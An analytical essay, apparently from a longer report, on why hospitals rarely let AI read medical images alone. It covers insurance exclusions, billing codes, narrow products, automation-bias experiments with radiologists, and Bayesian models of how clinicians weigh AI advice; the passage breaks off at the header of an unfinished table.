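Works in Progress reports that malpractice policies now often cover only interpretations that a licensed physician has reviewed, but doesn't identify a policy containing the wording it quotes. The exclusions that can be traced to particular insurers are mostly about something else. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes several of them:

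| Source of the exclusion | Type of policy | AI excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance Services Office, standard forms from January 2026 | General liability | Generative AI |
| Hamilton Select | Professional liability | Generative AI |
| Berkley | Described as "absolute" | Any use of AI by anyone |

A model that scores a scan for signs of a bleed is not generative in the ordinary sense, and malpractice claims normally fall under professional liability, not general liability. Berkley's wording is broad enough to include even assistive tools. However, AI Central's *The coverage gap* says Berkley's request to regulators concerned corporate liability policies, and that another insurer, AIG, had "no plans to implement" the exclusions it had requested. These documents show that insurers are nervous about AI, but not that malpractice insurers generally refuse to cover autonomous image reading.

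National Law Review's analysis suggests that assistive use is fairly safe for insurance purposes. If a doctor overlooks an AI's mistake, the result is an ordinary malpractice claim, which a professional liability policy should cover unless the policy has an exclusion. Coverage is less clear if no human made an error. A hospital considering autonomous AI would therefore have reason to get its insurer's agreement in writing, however good the audit is.

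Insurers also worry about many claims arising at once. Suppose a large group of radiologists makes mistakes that lead to about 100 claims every year. An AI that replaces them causes no claims in most years, but each year it has a 1% chance of developing a fault that leads to 10,000 claims. The long-run average is also 100 claims a year, but the fault could bankrupt the insurer. An audit in a normal year would find an excellent model. An insurer would want to know both the error rate and how quickly someone would notice a fault and switch the AI off. It might also insure a model at one hospital but refuse to cover the same model at 500.

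A vendor can take on some of this risk. Digital Diagnostics, which sells the autonomous eye-screening system IDx-DR, has product liability insurance and promises to compensate clinics that follow the label. The trial that supported the system's approval gave the company an estimate of the system's error rate in patients covered by the label. But an indemnity protects clinics only if the vendor can pay, and paying would be hardest if a fault affected every clinic at once.

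### Who pays for the AI

Each AI product can cost a hospital tens of thousands of dollars a year, according to *Premature Autopsy*, a book excerpt by Wachter, the chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco. If a hospital pays $50,000 a year for a tool that analyses 10,000 scans, it pays $5 per scan. A radiologist who earns the American average of $520,000 and works 2,000 hours a year costs about $4.30 a minute, so the tool has to save around 70 seconds per scan to pay for itself. An assistive tool may save no time if the radiologist has to check its results. Wachter quotes the radiologist Saurabh Jha, who compares current tools to a backseat driver who keeps pointing out hazards.

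An autonomous tool that replaced a two-minute reading would easily save enough in wages to cover its cost, so on that basis hospitals should prefer autonomous tools. But American billing rules discourage their use. According to Works in Progress, hospitals would have to seek exceptions to billing norms for scans that no doctor had read, and they might lose more in fees than they saved in wages.

The American Medical Association maintains the codes that American hospitals use to bill for medical services. It has proposed a framework for "clinically meaningful algorithmic analyses" that would let hospitals bill for an algorithm's interpretation of a scan without a physician performing the analysis, according to National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition*. The association already classifies AI services as assistive, augmentative or autonomous.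 It often gives new technologies temporary "Category III" codes while it collects data on their use and results, and these codes can expire if the evidence is too weak. A code lets a hospital submit a bill but doesn't oblige an insurer to pay it.

Medicare already pays extra for some imaging AI. In August 2026, it approved an add-on payment for an Aidoc product that checks body CT scans for a broad set of urgent findings, according to a company announcement reported in Imaging Technology News' *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (2026). The payment applies to eligible hospital inpatients. Medicare's outpatient system also increasingly pays for software that takes measurements from scans, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Where We Are Seeing Traction with AI Reimbursement for Quantitative Algorithms* (2026). Medicare has proposed a temporary outpatient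 payment category for clinical AI, and ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes a draft law that would create another payment route.

These changes make it possible to test whether payment is the main obstacle. If it is, use should rise soon after Medicare starts paying for a product, even if nobody has learned anything new about its errors. Older mammography software spread after Medicare began paying for it, which fits this prediction. But assistive AI can spread without payment for each use, since most British radiology departments use AI in a health service that doesn't normally bill patients' insurers.

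Medicare's add-on payments have not always required strong evidence of benefit. Holland & Knight's *CMS Releases Fiscal Year 2027 IPPS And LTCH Final Rule* reports that Medicare approved 19 new technologies of all kinds for the 2027 financial year, 16 of them through an easier route for certain products, including those the FDA designates as breakthrough devices. Medicare will close that route to applications for the 2028 financial year onwards, so companies will have to meet the usual criteria, including substantial clinical improvement. That will make measured performance more important to payment.

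### Narrow products

Even a perfectly audited model saves little reading time if it detects only one of the problems a scan might show, because a radiologist still has to look for everything else. Wachter describes a demonstration of fracture software that found a break in one forearm bone but missed a break an inch away in the other, because the company hadn't trained it on that bone. An abdominal CT of a patient with unexplained weight loss could reveal any of hundreds of diagnoses.

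About 60% of models cover stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer, which account for only a minority of American imaging, according to Works in Progress. Developers find it easier to train models on common scans with many labelled examples, and ultrasound is difficult because operators take images from many angles. Regulation is also an obstacle. Wachter says FDA approval can cost more than $1 million for each additional use.

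Radiologists also use information from outside the scan. Wachter recalls that in the early years of AIDS, his chest radiologist would call a faint smudge normal in one patient and a dangerous pneumonia in another, depending on the patient's risk of HIV. They may also compare a CT scan with an ultrasound from four months earlier and an MRI from two years earlier. A model given only the current image can't do either, though newer systems may be able to use patient records and earlier scans.

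The auditability and narrow-task explanations predict opposite responses to broader products. If narrowness is the obstacle, hospitals should more readily adopt tools that cover a whole examination, and use them with less human reading. If auditability is the obstacle, hospitals should resist broad tools more, because each extra finding they cover makes them harder to audit. Aidoc's product is an early broader tool, but it only reorders the queue. A tool that issued complete reports on routine scans would be a better test.

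### Other work and rising demand

Radiologists also advise other doctors, supervise scans, teach and perform procedures. The study that found radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images overstates this other work for those who mostly interpret images. A reader of the Works in Progress essay pointed out that talking to colleagues took only 17.8% of the time in that study.

The share of the day that radiologists spend reading scans matters for employment. If AI took over all the reading, 64% of the work would remain in a department where reading takes up 36% of the day, but only 20% where it takes up 80%. But radiologists' other work can't explain why they still read nearly every image, because a hospital could give the reading to AI and leave them the rest. The explanation is stronger where the tasks are hard to separate, as when a surgeon wants to discuss a scan with someone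 who has studied it. If it is right, autonomous reading would arrive first at companies whose radiologists read scans remotely and do little else, even if those companies were no better at measuring errors.

Growing demand can also protect jobs. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. Works in Progress reports that hospitals laid off no radiologists as they went digital, and that American imaging per 1,000 insured patients grew by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Reading 60% more scans would take about 26% more of radiologists' time if productivity rose by 27%, but 19% less if it rose by 98%. Demand therefore protects radiologists' jobs only if it grows faster than their productivity. Faster reading was also probably not the only reason doctors ordered more scans.

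Rising demand is a poor explanation for the limited use of AI. A hospital with too few radiologists has more to gain from autonomous reading, so a shortage should speed up its adoption. If AI were reading many scans alone and radiologists were still busy, rising demand could help explain why. At present radiologists read almost all scans, so their continued employment doesn't need a special explanation.

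### Where measured errors affect the other obstacles

An insurer has to estimate its losses before it can set a price. Suppose that an autonomous AI screens 10,000 people, 60 of whom have cancer, and misses 6 of the cancers. If one missed cancer in ten leads to a payout of $500,000, the expected cost is $300,000, or $30 per examination. If the insurer knows only that the AI's sensitivity is between 80% and 95%, it should expect between 3 and 12 missed cancers, and a cost of $15 to $60 per examination. A better audit would narrow that range. The insurer would still have to estimate how many patients will sue and what courts will award them, which may be harder than estimating the error rate because there are so few precedents.

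A payer needs to know how much the AI improves on what doctors already do. This requires comparing how many diseases doctors find, and how many unnecessary tests result, with and without the AI. An audit of the software alone would provide only part of this information.

Liability can also make errors harder to measure. If radiologists fear the consequences of disagreeing with the AI, they will accept more of its false flags, and their signed reports will contain fewer disagreements for an auditor to investigate. Having radiologists read the scan before they see the AI's output could help with both problems, if the hospital records their initial opinion.

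Bettelheim reports that the American Medical Association wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. A company that had to buy insurance would have a commercial reason to measure its product's errors in hospitals, because an insurer could charge more, or refuse cover, if it didn't.

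## What clinicians do when the AI is wrong

In assistive use, the radiologist who signs the report is supposed to catch the AI's mistakes. Researchers test this by giving clinicians wrong advice, usually without warning them, and comparing their answers with the ones they give without AI or with correct advice. In most of these experiments, wrong advice made clinicians less accurate, and some radiologists missed cancers they had found without AI. It is harder to say how often this happens in hospitals, because the experiments were mostly small and used unusual sets of cases.

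### How wrong advice enters a reading

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error that automation can cause. People make omission errors when they overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors when they adopt incorrect output without evaluating it critically (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026, *Stuck on Suggestions*). A radiologist makes an omission error by clearing a mammogram that shows cancer because the AI marked nothing on it, and a commission error by recalling a woman for tests because the AI marked a harmless cyst. Some products label a whole image "normal". A radiologist who agrees with that label when it is wrong has technically accepted a false statement, but it makes sense to count this as an omission error because the result is still a missed disease.

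Radiologists make omission errors partly because they search less where the AI has marked nothing. The eye-tracking study *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* compared how radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. With AI, they looked longer at suspicious areas and covered less of the rest of the breast. Their overall accuracy improved, and Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports no significant change in reading time. This way of reading works well if the cancer is in a marked area, but a cancer that the AI missed is in the part of the breast that now gets less attention.

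A radiologist who relaxes after the AI gives an all-clear is responding to real information. In the earlier example of 10,000 screening examinations, a person's chance of having cancer falls from 0.6% to 0.07% when the AI clears them. Spending less time on the cleared examinations would be sensible if the only aim were to use radiologists' time efficiently, but those examinations include all six of the cancers the AI missed.

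Advice can also act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. Researchers measure how far somebody moves towards advice with the "weight of advice":

*weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)*

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 30% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, the AI's estimate is 50%, and the pathologist settles on 40%. The pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 percentage points towards the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the AI, and 1 means adopting its answer. According to Rosbach and colleagues, a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of the first estimate, but people on average give advice a weight of only about 0.3. Moving towards the AI's answer is therefore not a mistake in itself, but it becomes one when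 clinicians give the same weight to advice that the image contradicts.

Clinicians sometimes follow the AI even when they doubt it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked radiologists for their impressions after an experiment on aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries). Two said they would have felt compelled to follow up on the AI's findings for legal reasons even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm. Another pointed out that referring doctors are unsettled when they hear of a positive AI result, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it. Many also assumed that the company had tuned its software to catch nearly everything, and they worried little about aneurysms it might have missed.

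People defer to other people much as they defer to AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as either an AI's or a human expert's. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Replacing the AI with a second doctor might therefore not solve the problem if the first doctor could see the second one's opinion.

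### Wrong categories on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that runs from clearly negative to highly suggestive of cancer. The radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen it. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

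| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), which also reports that the most experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience. Of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, an inexperienced radiologist typically rated two or three correctly and a very experienced one five or six. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most biased by suggestions of a category that was too high, scoring 4.0 on the team's measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced group and 1.2 for the very experienced one.

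These differences are large, but they compare wrong suggestions with right ones rather than AI with no AI. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly by themselves, the right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 percentage points and the wrong ones lowered it by about 40. If they would have rated only 40% correctly, the gain was about 40 points and the loss about 20. Without results for unaided reading, the 60-point difference doesn't show how much the right suggestions helped and how much the wrong ones hurt.

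A wrong category is also less serious than a wrong diagnosis. A woman returns to routine screening whether her mammogram is rated "negative" or "benign", the two lowest ordinary categories, so confusing them doesn't change her care. The 80% of ratings that inexperienced radiologists got wrong may include many errors of this kind.

### Cancers that the AI missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, measured the harm more directly, because they recorded what each reader did without AI. They tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, read the same 60 with a commercial product from Lunit, which marked any area it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers the product had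 missed and 14 healthy cases in which it had marked something. They used pathology or three years of follow-up to establish which cases were cancer.

On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (ten cancers) without AI to 39% (five or six) with it. These figures are close to the 70% and 40% assumed in the earlier example of an audit against signed reports.

On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers also made slightly fewer fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot), at 0.44 per second compared with 0.47 without AI. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that Taib and colleagues attribute the missed cancers to reduced search effort. But over a 25-second reading, the difference is about 11 fixations instead of 12. That seems too small to explain why readers missed nearly half of the cancers they had found without AI,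 unless the lost fixation was often the one that would have landed on the cancer. Some readers may have looked straight at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

On the healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. One possible reason is that readers can find a mark with a low score reassuring. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI displayed three marks with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on it without AI, but only two did with AI.

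The readers may also have become less willing to recall patients by the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity whatever the AI displayed. The experiment can't rule this out because the AI round always came second. A comparison group that read the cases twice without AI would have helped test this.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found the same combination in a larger set of cases. The study used a Lunit product on mammograms from 758 Swedish women, half of whom had cancer, and included the product's errors as they occurred instead of selecting them. Two radiologists read each mammogram, first without AI and at least six weeks later with it. If either was suspicious, a consensus discussion followed.

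| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

The radiologists' results moved towards the AI's on both measures. With AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed without it, a net loss of 23. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. After seeing the AI's result, individual readers dropped a suspicion 168 times and added one only six times. Of the dropped suspicions, 111 were false alarms and 57 were cancers.

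Al-Bazzaz and colleagues conclude that readers were more likely to drop a correct suspicion when the signs of cancer were subtle, but their published counts don't clearly support this. Readers dropped their suspicion in 46 of 202 readings with architectural distortion, where the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, and in 17 of 215 with calcifications, which are easier to see. But 36 of the 46 changes were correct, compared with 5 of the 17, so readers wrongly dropped a suspicion in about 5% of readings in both groups. The AI seems to have helped readers resolve ambiguous distortions but mostly misled them on calcifications, though 17 changes are too few to be sure.

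Omission errors were a problem with older software too. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) had one group of readers interpret mammograms with computer prompts and another group without. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) report in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* that when the software failed to mark a cancer, 21% of readers with prompts recognised it, compared with 46% of those without. The two groups contained different people, so some of the gap could reflect differences in skill.

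Bernstein and colleagues avoided that problem by having the same radiologists read 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. The radiologists decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. In three of the sessions, they saw a label of "normal" or "abnormal" from what they believed was an AI. The researchers had chosen the labels themselves and made 12 wrong, labelling four cancers normal and eight healthy X-rays abnormal. The team excluded one of the six radiologists, who had suspected that the experiment was about his or her own behaviour.

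Without AI, the other five radiologists had an estimated miss rate of 2.7% on the four cancers. With the wrong labels, the rate was between 21% and 33%, depending on the session. On the eight healthy X-rays, they recommended an unnecessary CT scan 51% of the time without AI and 80% to 86% of the time with it. Five radiologists and four cancers give only 20 readings per session, so it is very uncertain how much the miss rate rose. It is much clearer that it did rise, because the confidence interval for the session without AI ended at 16% and the interval for the worst session began at 21.5%.

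In one session, the radiologists believed the hospital would delete the AI's results instead of keeping them in the patient's file. They accepted somewhat fewer false alarms in that session than in the equivalent one where they believed the hospital would keep the results (80.5% compared with 86.0%). This fits the idea that some deference comes from worry about leaving a record of disagreement. The corresponding difference in missed cancers (26.7% compared with 33.0%) could easily be due to chance.

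### False alarms and experience

The aneurysm experiment focused on false alarms. Kim and colleagues had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, once with a commercial AI product and once without. The AI raised at least one false alarm on half of the scans. Before starting, the radiologists saw five examples of correct AI findings, and they were told to look at the AI's marks before the original images.

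The radiologists rated how likely an aneurysm was at each place the AI had wrongly marked. Without AI, the three inexperienced radiologists were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 ratings. With AI, they were certain in 7, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these false findings instead of 9. For the three moderately experienced radiologists, the number of certain ratings fell from 18 to 14, which could be chance. The three very experienced radiologists gave 19 such ratings both with and without AI.

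The inexperienced radiologists also gained the most. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but this drop was not statistically significant. All three groups read faster with AI. A department with many trainees might reasonably accept extra MRI scans in exchange for fewer missed aneurysms. The experiment was not designed to show what happens when the AI overlooks an aneurysm, so it can't support the radiologists' assumption that such a miss would rarely matter.

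Experience seems to protect radiologists more from the AI's false alarms than from its misses. The ten experienced readers in the eye-tracking study coped well with wrong marks, but their sensitivity fell by 32 points on cancers that the AI had not marked. Readers can recognise a false mark by judging one place on the image, which experts do well, but to notice a missed cancer they have to search the rest of the image as thoroughly as they would without the AI.

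Skilled readers may lose more accuracy by relying on software, because they find more of the cancers it misses. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues in which mammography prompts raised the sensitivity of the least discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points and lowered that of the six most discriminating by 14.5 points. An average across all readers would have hidden both effects. However, the larger effect was measured in only six readers, and the software was of the older kind.

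### Time pressure and written advice

Radiologists and pathologists usually work faster than volunteers in an experiment. Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure by asking 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts had a time limit for half of the images in each round.

The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but about 7% of the time, an expert whose unaided answer was right switched to a wrong one after receiving wrong advice. Time pressure did not make these switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and its influence grew when time was short. Experts with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less.

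The 7% cannot be compared directly with the seemingly larger effect that Dratsch and colleagues found, because the two experiments counted different things. Rosbach and colleagues counted only answers that had been right without AI. Dratsch and colleagues counted every wrong rating that followed a wrong suggestion, including ratings that the radiologist would have got wrong anyway. Rosbach and colleagues also cite earlier research in other medical fields, in which users changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of consultations with decision-support software. A meta-analysis they cite, covering tasks such as reading electrocardiograms, found that incorrect advice from such software increased the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

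Wrong advice from language models can mislead doctors too. Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the cases, and those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. This happened even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. It also tested reasoning about written cases, which is a different task from finding an abnormality on an image.

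### How much carries over to hospitals

The experiments used different sources of advice, and the advice was wrong at very different rates. The last two rows of the table cover tasks other than radiologists' image reading. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), radiographers interpreted X-rays of arms and hands.

| Experiment | Source of the advice | Cases with wrong advice | Effect of wrong advice |
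|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Simulated AI | 12 of 40 | 20–46% of ratings correct, compared with 80–82% after right advice |
| Taib and colleagues | Commercial product | 28 of 60 | Sensitivity of 39% on missed cancers, compared with 71% unaided |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Simulated AI | 12 of 90 | 21–33% of the mislabelled cancers missed, compared with 3% unaided |
| Kim and colleagues | Commercial product | 10 of 20 | Inexperienced readers certain of no aneurysm in 23% of ratings, compared with 63% unaided |
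| Rainey and colleagues | Research model | 9 of 21 | AI feedback did not improve accuracy, as it generally did when right |
| Qazi and colleagues | Language model with planted errors | 3 of 6 | Less accurate reasoning |

Sánchez objects that the error rate in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues is far above that of products in clinical use. The objection is fair if the rate refers to all examinations. In the earlier screening example, the AI misses a cancer in 6 of 10,000 examinations, while the product in the eye-tracking study missed one in 14 of 60. The objection is less convincing if the rate refers only to patients with cancer. The AI in the eye-tracking study missed 35% of the 40 cancers. In the Swedish sample, where nobody selected the errors, a product from the same company missed 31% at the threshold used there. The experiments are unusual mainly because they include so many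 patients with cancer.

The design of these experiments probably exaggerates how much AI errors reduce clinicians' accuracy. When researchers choose the AI's errors, they can include mistakes that a real product would seldom make. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists found nearly all of the four mislabelled cancers without the AI's help, so wrong output could lower their performance a lot. The findings that a real product misses are often hard for people to spot too, so those misses can lower a radiologist's performance less.

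Readers in experiments also tend to have less information with which to contradict the AI. The Swedish radiologists had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and the readers of chest X-rays had only a frontal view and no patient history. Since no patient depended on their answers, some may have accepted advice they would have questioned in a clinic.

Other features probably hide part of the effect, especially for omission errors. People tend to miss a target more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites research in which accurate computer prompts reduced this effect but inaccurate ones led people to miss more cancers. The Swedish study suggests how much the setting can matter. When half of the women had cancer, radiologists without AI found 81% of the cancers, whereas the original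 radiologists had found 61% of them in routine screening. The study radiologists also recalled a third of the healthy women, compared with about 2% in the original screening. Radiologists who expect cancer in half of the examinations will probably search carefully even if the AI has marked nothing, but this is harder to keep up when only one examination in 170 shows cancer.

Frequent errors can also lead people to trust the AI less. Rainey and colleagues tested 94 radiographers and students with a model that had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from a hospital. The participants' trust in the model fell during the study, although each saw only three examinations and nobody told them the correct diagnoses. If people can detect a poor model this quickly, they may defer less to the AI in experiments with many wrong answers than they would to a good product.

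A radiologist who works with a good product sees it give correct advice thousands of times, so the practice rounds with correct advice that the researchers used to build trust may exaggerate the effect less than they seem to. In the screening example, the AI misses a cancer in about one of every 1,700 examinations, and the radiologist may not find out for a year. According to Hall, the readers in the eye-tracking study had little experience with AI. Radiologists who use it daily might trust it more, but they might also have learned where it tends to fail.

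The lack of consequences may affect misses and false alarms in opposite ways. Radiologists who worry about missing a real patient's cancer might search more thoroughly than study volunteers do. That worry and the fear of a lawsuit might also make them follow up more false alarms. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce these pressures. But they told the radiologists that colleagues would evaluate their performance, and often tested them on days without clinical work, when they were probably less tired. Both would tend to make the readings more careful than usual.

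None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether people's unaided skill declines. Sánchez describes a study of four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy. In procedures without AI, experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients could explain the drop. If something similar happens in radiology, comparing radiologists with and without AI would underestimate how much accuracy they lose by relying on it, because their unaided reading would have become worse too.

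Radiologists may find as many cancers overall with AI as without it, even if they find far fewer of the ones the AI misses. Suppose their sensitivity on those cancers falls by 32 percentage points, as in the eye-tracking study. If the AI flags 90% of cancers, this lowers overall sensitivity by 3.2 points, which radiologists can offset if their sensitivity on the flagged cancers rises by 3.6 points. If the AI flags only 69%, as in the Swedish sample, the loss is 9.9 points, and sensitivity on the flagged cancers would need to rise by about 14 points. That is much harder if radiologists already find most of those cancers, and the Swedish radiologists did find fewer cancers with AI than without it.

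A hospital would need its own figures to make this calculation, because the loss depends on its radiologists and on the product. It could get these figures from the random sample of blinded readings described earlier and the cases that radiologists read with AI.

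## How clinicians weigh AI advice against their own reading

Radiologists lose accuracy when they follow wrong advice and when they dismiss correct advice. Under-reliance means giving correct advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. To judge whether a radiologist relies on AI too much or too little, researchers need a standard for how far an AI result should change the radiologist's mind, which Bayes' rule provides.

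### How far an AI result should move a radiologist

Bayes' rule uses odds, meaning the probability that a patient has a disease divided by the probability that the patient does not:

*odds after the AI result = odds before it × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how many times as often the AI gives a given result to people with the disease as to people without it. In the earlier screening example, the AI flags 90% of people with cancer and 10% of people without it, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 9.

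Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of cancer (odds of 0.25). A flag from the AI should multiply those odds by 9, to 2.25, a probability of 69%. Researchers usually use a logarithmic scale to measure the weight people give to advice, so a radiologist who gives the flag half its proper weight multiplies the odds by 3, the square root of 9, and reaches only 43%. If this radiologist orders further tests only when cancer is more likely than not, the patient won't get them.

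The figure of 9 is an average, and it may be wrong for a particular patient because the radiologist's and the AI's readings come from the same image. Suppose 100 patients have a faint shadow that makes the radiologist estimate a 20% chance of cancer, and 20 of them do have it. If the shadow doesn't affect the AI's error rates, the AI flags 18 of the 20 patients with cancer and 8 of the other 80, so 18 of the 26 flagged patients (69%) have cancer. But if the shadow causes the AI to flag 40 of the 80 patients without cancer, only 18 of the 58 flagged patients (31%) have it. In that case, a radiologist who treats the two readings as independent counts the shadow twice and estimates a 69% chance of cancer instead of 31%.

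### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues compared radiologists with this standard in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023). They recruited 227 radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and gave them old chest X-rays from Stanford. The radiologists read some X-rays with predictions from CheXpert, an AI research model that gives a probability for each finding, and some without. They also had the patient's clinical history for some X-rays but not others.

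Some of the radiologists read the same X-rays with and without AI, so the team could see how the AI changed each person's estimate. The main results cover two broad categories, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The reference standard was the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that panel.

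The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and the radiologist's estimate would have reached 0.88. When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but on average they became no more accurate and took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not use, reduced their average error by 4%.

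The average effect of AI assistance included both gains and losses. Radiologists did better with AI when it predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. AI also improved the readings of radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the readings of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

To explain this, the team fitted a version of Bayes' rule with two adjustable weights:

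*log odds after the AI result = b × log likelihood ratio + d × log of the radiologist's own odds*

For somebody who follows Bayes' rule perfectly, *b* and *d* both equal 1. The best-fitting values were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so the radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own reading. With these weights, the radiologist who starts at 20% and sees a flag with a likelihood ratio of 9 would move to about 34% instead of 69%.

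Under-reliance can't by itself explain why AI made some readings worse, because a radiologist who adjusts in the right direction, but not far enough, should still decide at least as well as without AI. The radiologists must have been making another mistake too. In the model that best fitted their answers, they treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading.

This mistake can even move a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain finding, and the AI gives one patient a probability of 30%. If the radiologist has already noticed a shadow on the X-ray that usually leads the AI to predict 60%, the lower prediction should make them less worried, even though 30% is above the average for all patients. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that ignoring the overlap would push radiologists the wrong way in 22.5% of readings.

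The researchers also considered whether fear of lawsuits had made radiologists willing to raise their estimates but not to lower them. The data don't fit this, because radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. Radiologists underweighted the AI in every version of the model, but the exact weights are less certain. A version that fully accounted for the overlap gave a *b* of 0.53, although it fitted the data worse, and the researchers had not registered their estimation method in advance. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on how people respond to AI recommendations, also found underweighting.

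Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction and a cost of $10 for a radiologist's time. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case alone if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis is costly enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Few cases should go to a radiologist who sees the prediction, unless radiologists can learn to combine it correctly with their own reading.

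This calculation considers one finding at a time, but somebody has to check a real X-ray for every possible finding. A hospital would also need to know how accurate its own AI is at each level of confidence before it could divide up cases this way, so the proposal depends on a good audit. The radiologists were also unfamiliar with the tool, and radiologists with more practice using it might combine the information better.

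### Over-reliance and under-reliance in the same person

A radiologist can rely on AI too little for one patient and too much for the next while giving it the same weight both times. Suppose the model described earlier, which mistakes surgical staples for haemorrhages, flags every scan with staples. A flag on those scans carries no information, so its likelihood ratio is 1, while flags on other scans have a likelihood ratio of 9. A radiologist who doesn't know this might give every flag half the weight that a likelihood ratio of 9 deserves.

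| Scan | Radiologist's estimate before the flag | Likelihood ratio of the flag | Correct estimate after the flag | Radiologist's estimate after the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No staples | 20% | 9 | 69% | 43% |
| Staples | 30% | 1 | 30% | 56% |

If the radiologist reports a bleed whenever it seems more likely than not, the flag on the first scan changes too little and the flag on the second changes too much. Yet the radiologist's two final estimates average about 50%, as do the two correct ones, so a study that looked only at average reliance would find nothing wrong. Telling the radiologist to trust the AI more would help with the first scan but make the second worse. Telling the radiologist about the staples would be more useful, but that requires an audit that breaks errors down by type of patient.

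Something similar happened in the chest X-ray experiment. Agarwal and colleagues sorted readings by what should happen if a radiologist ignored the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own:

| Expected effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Observed change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
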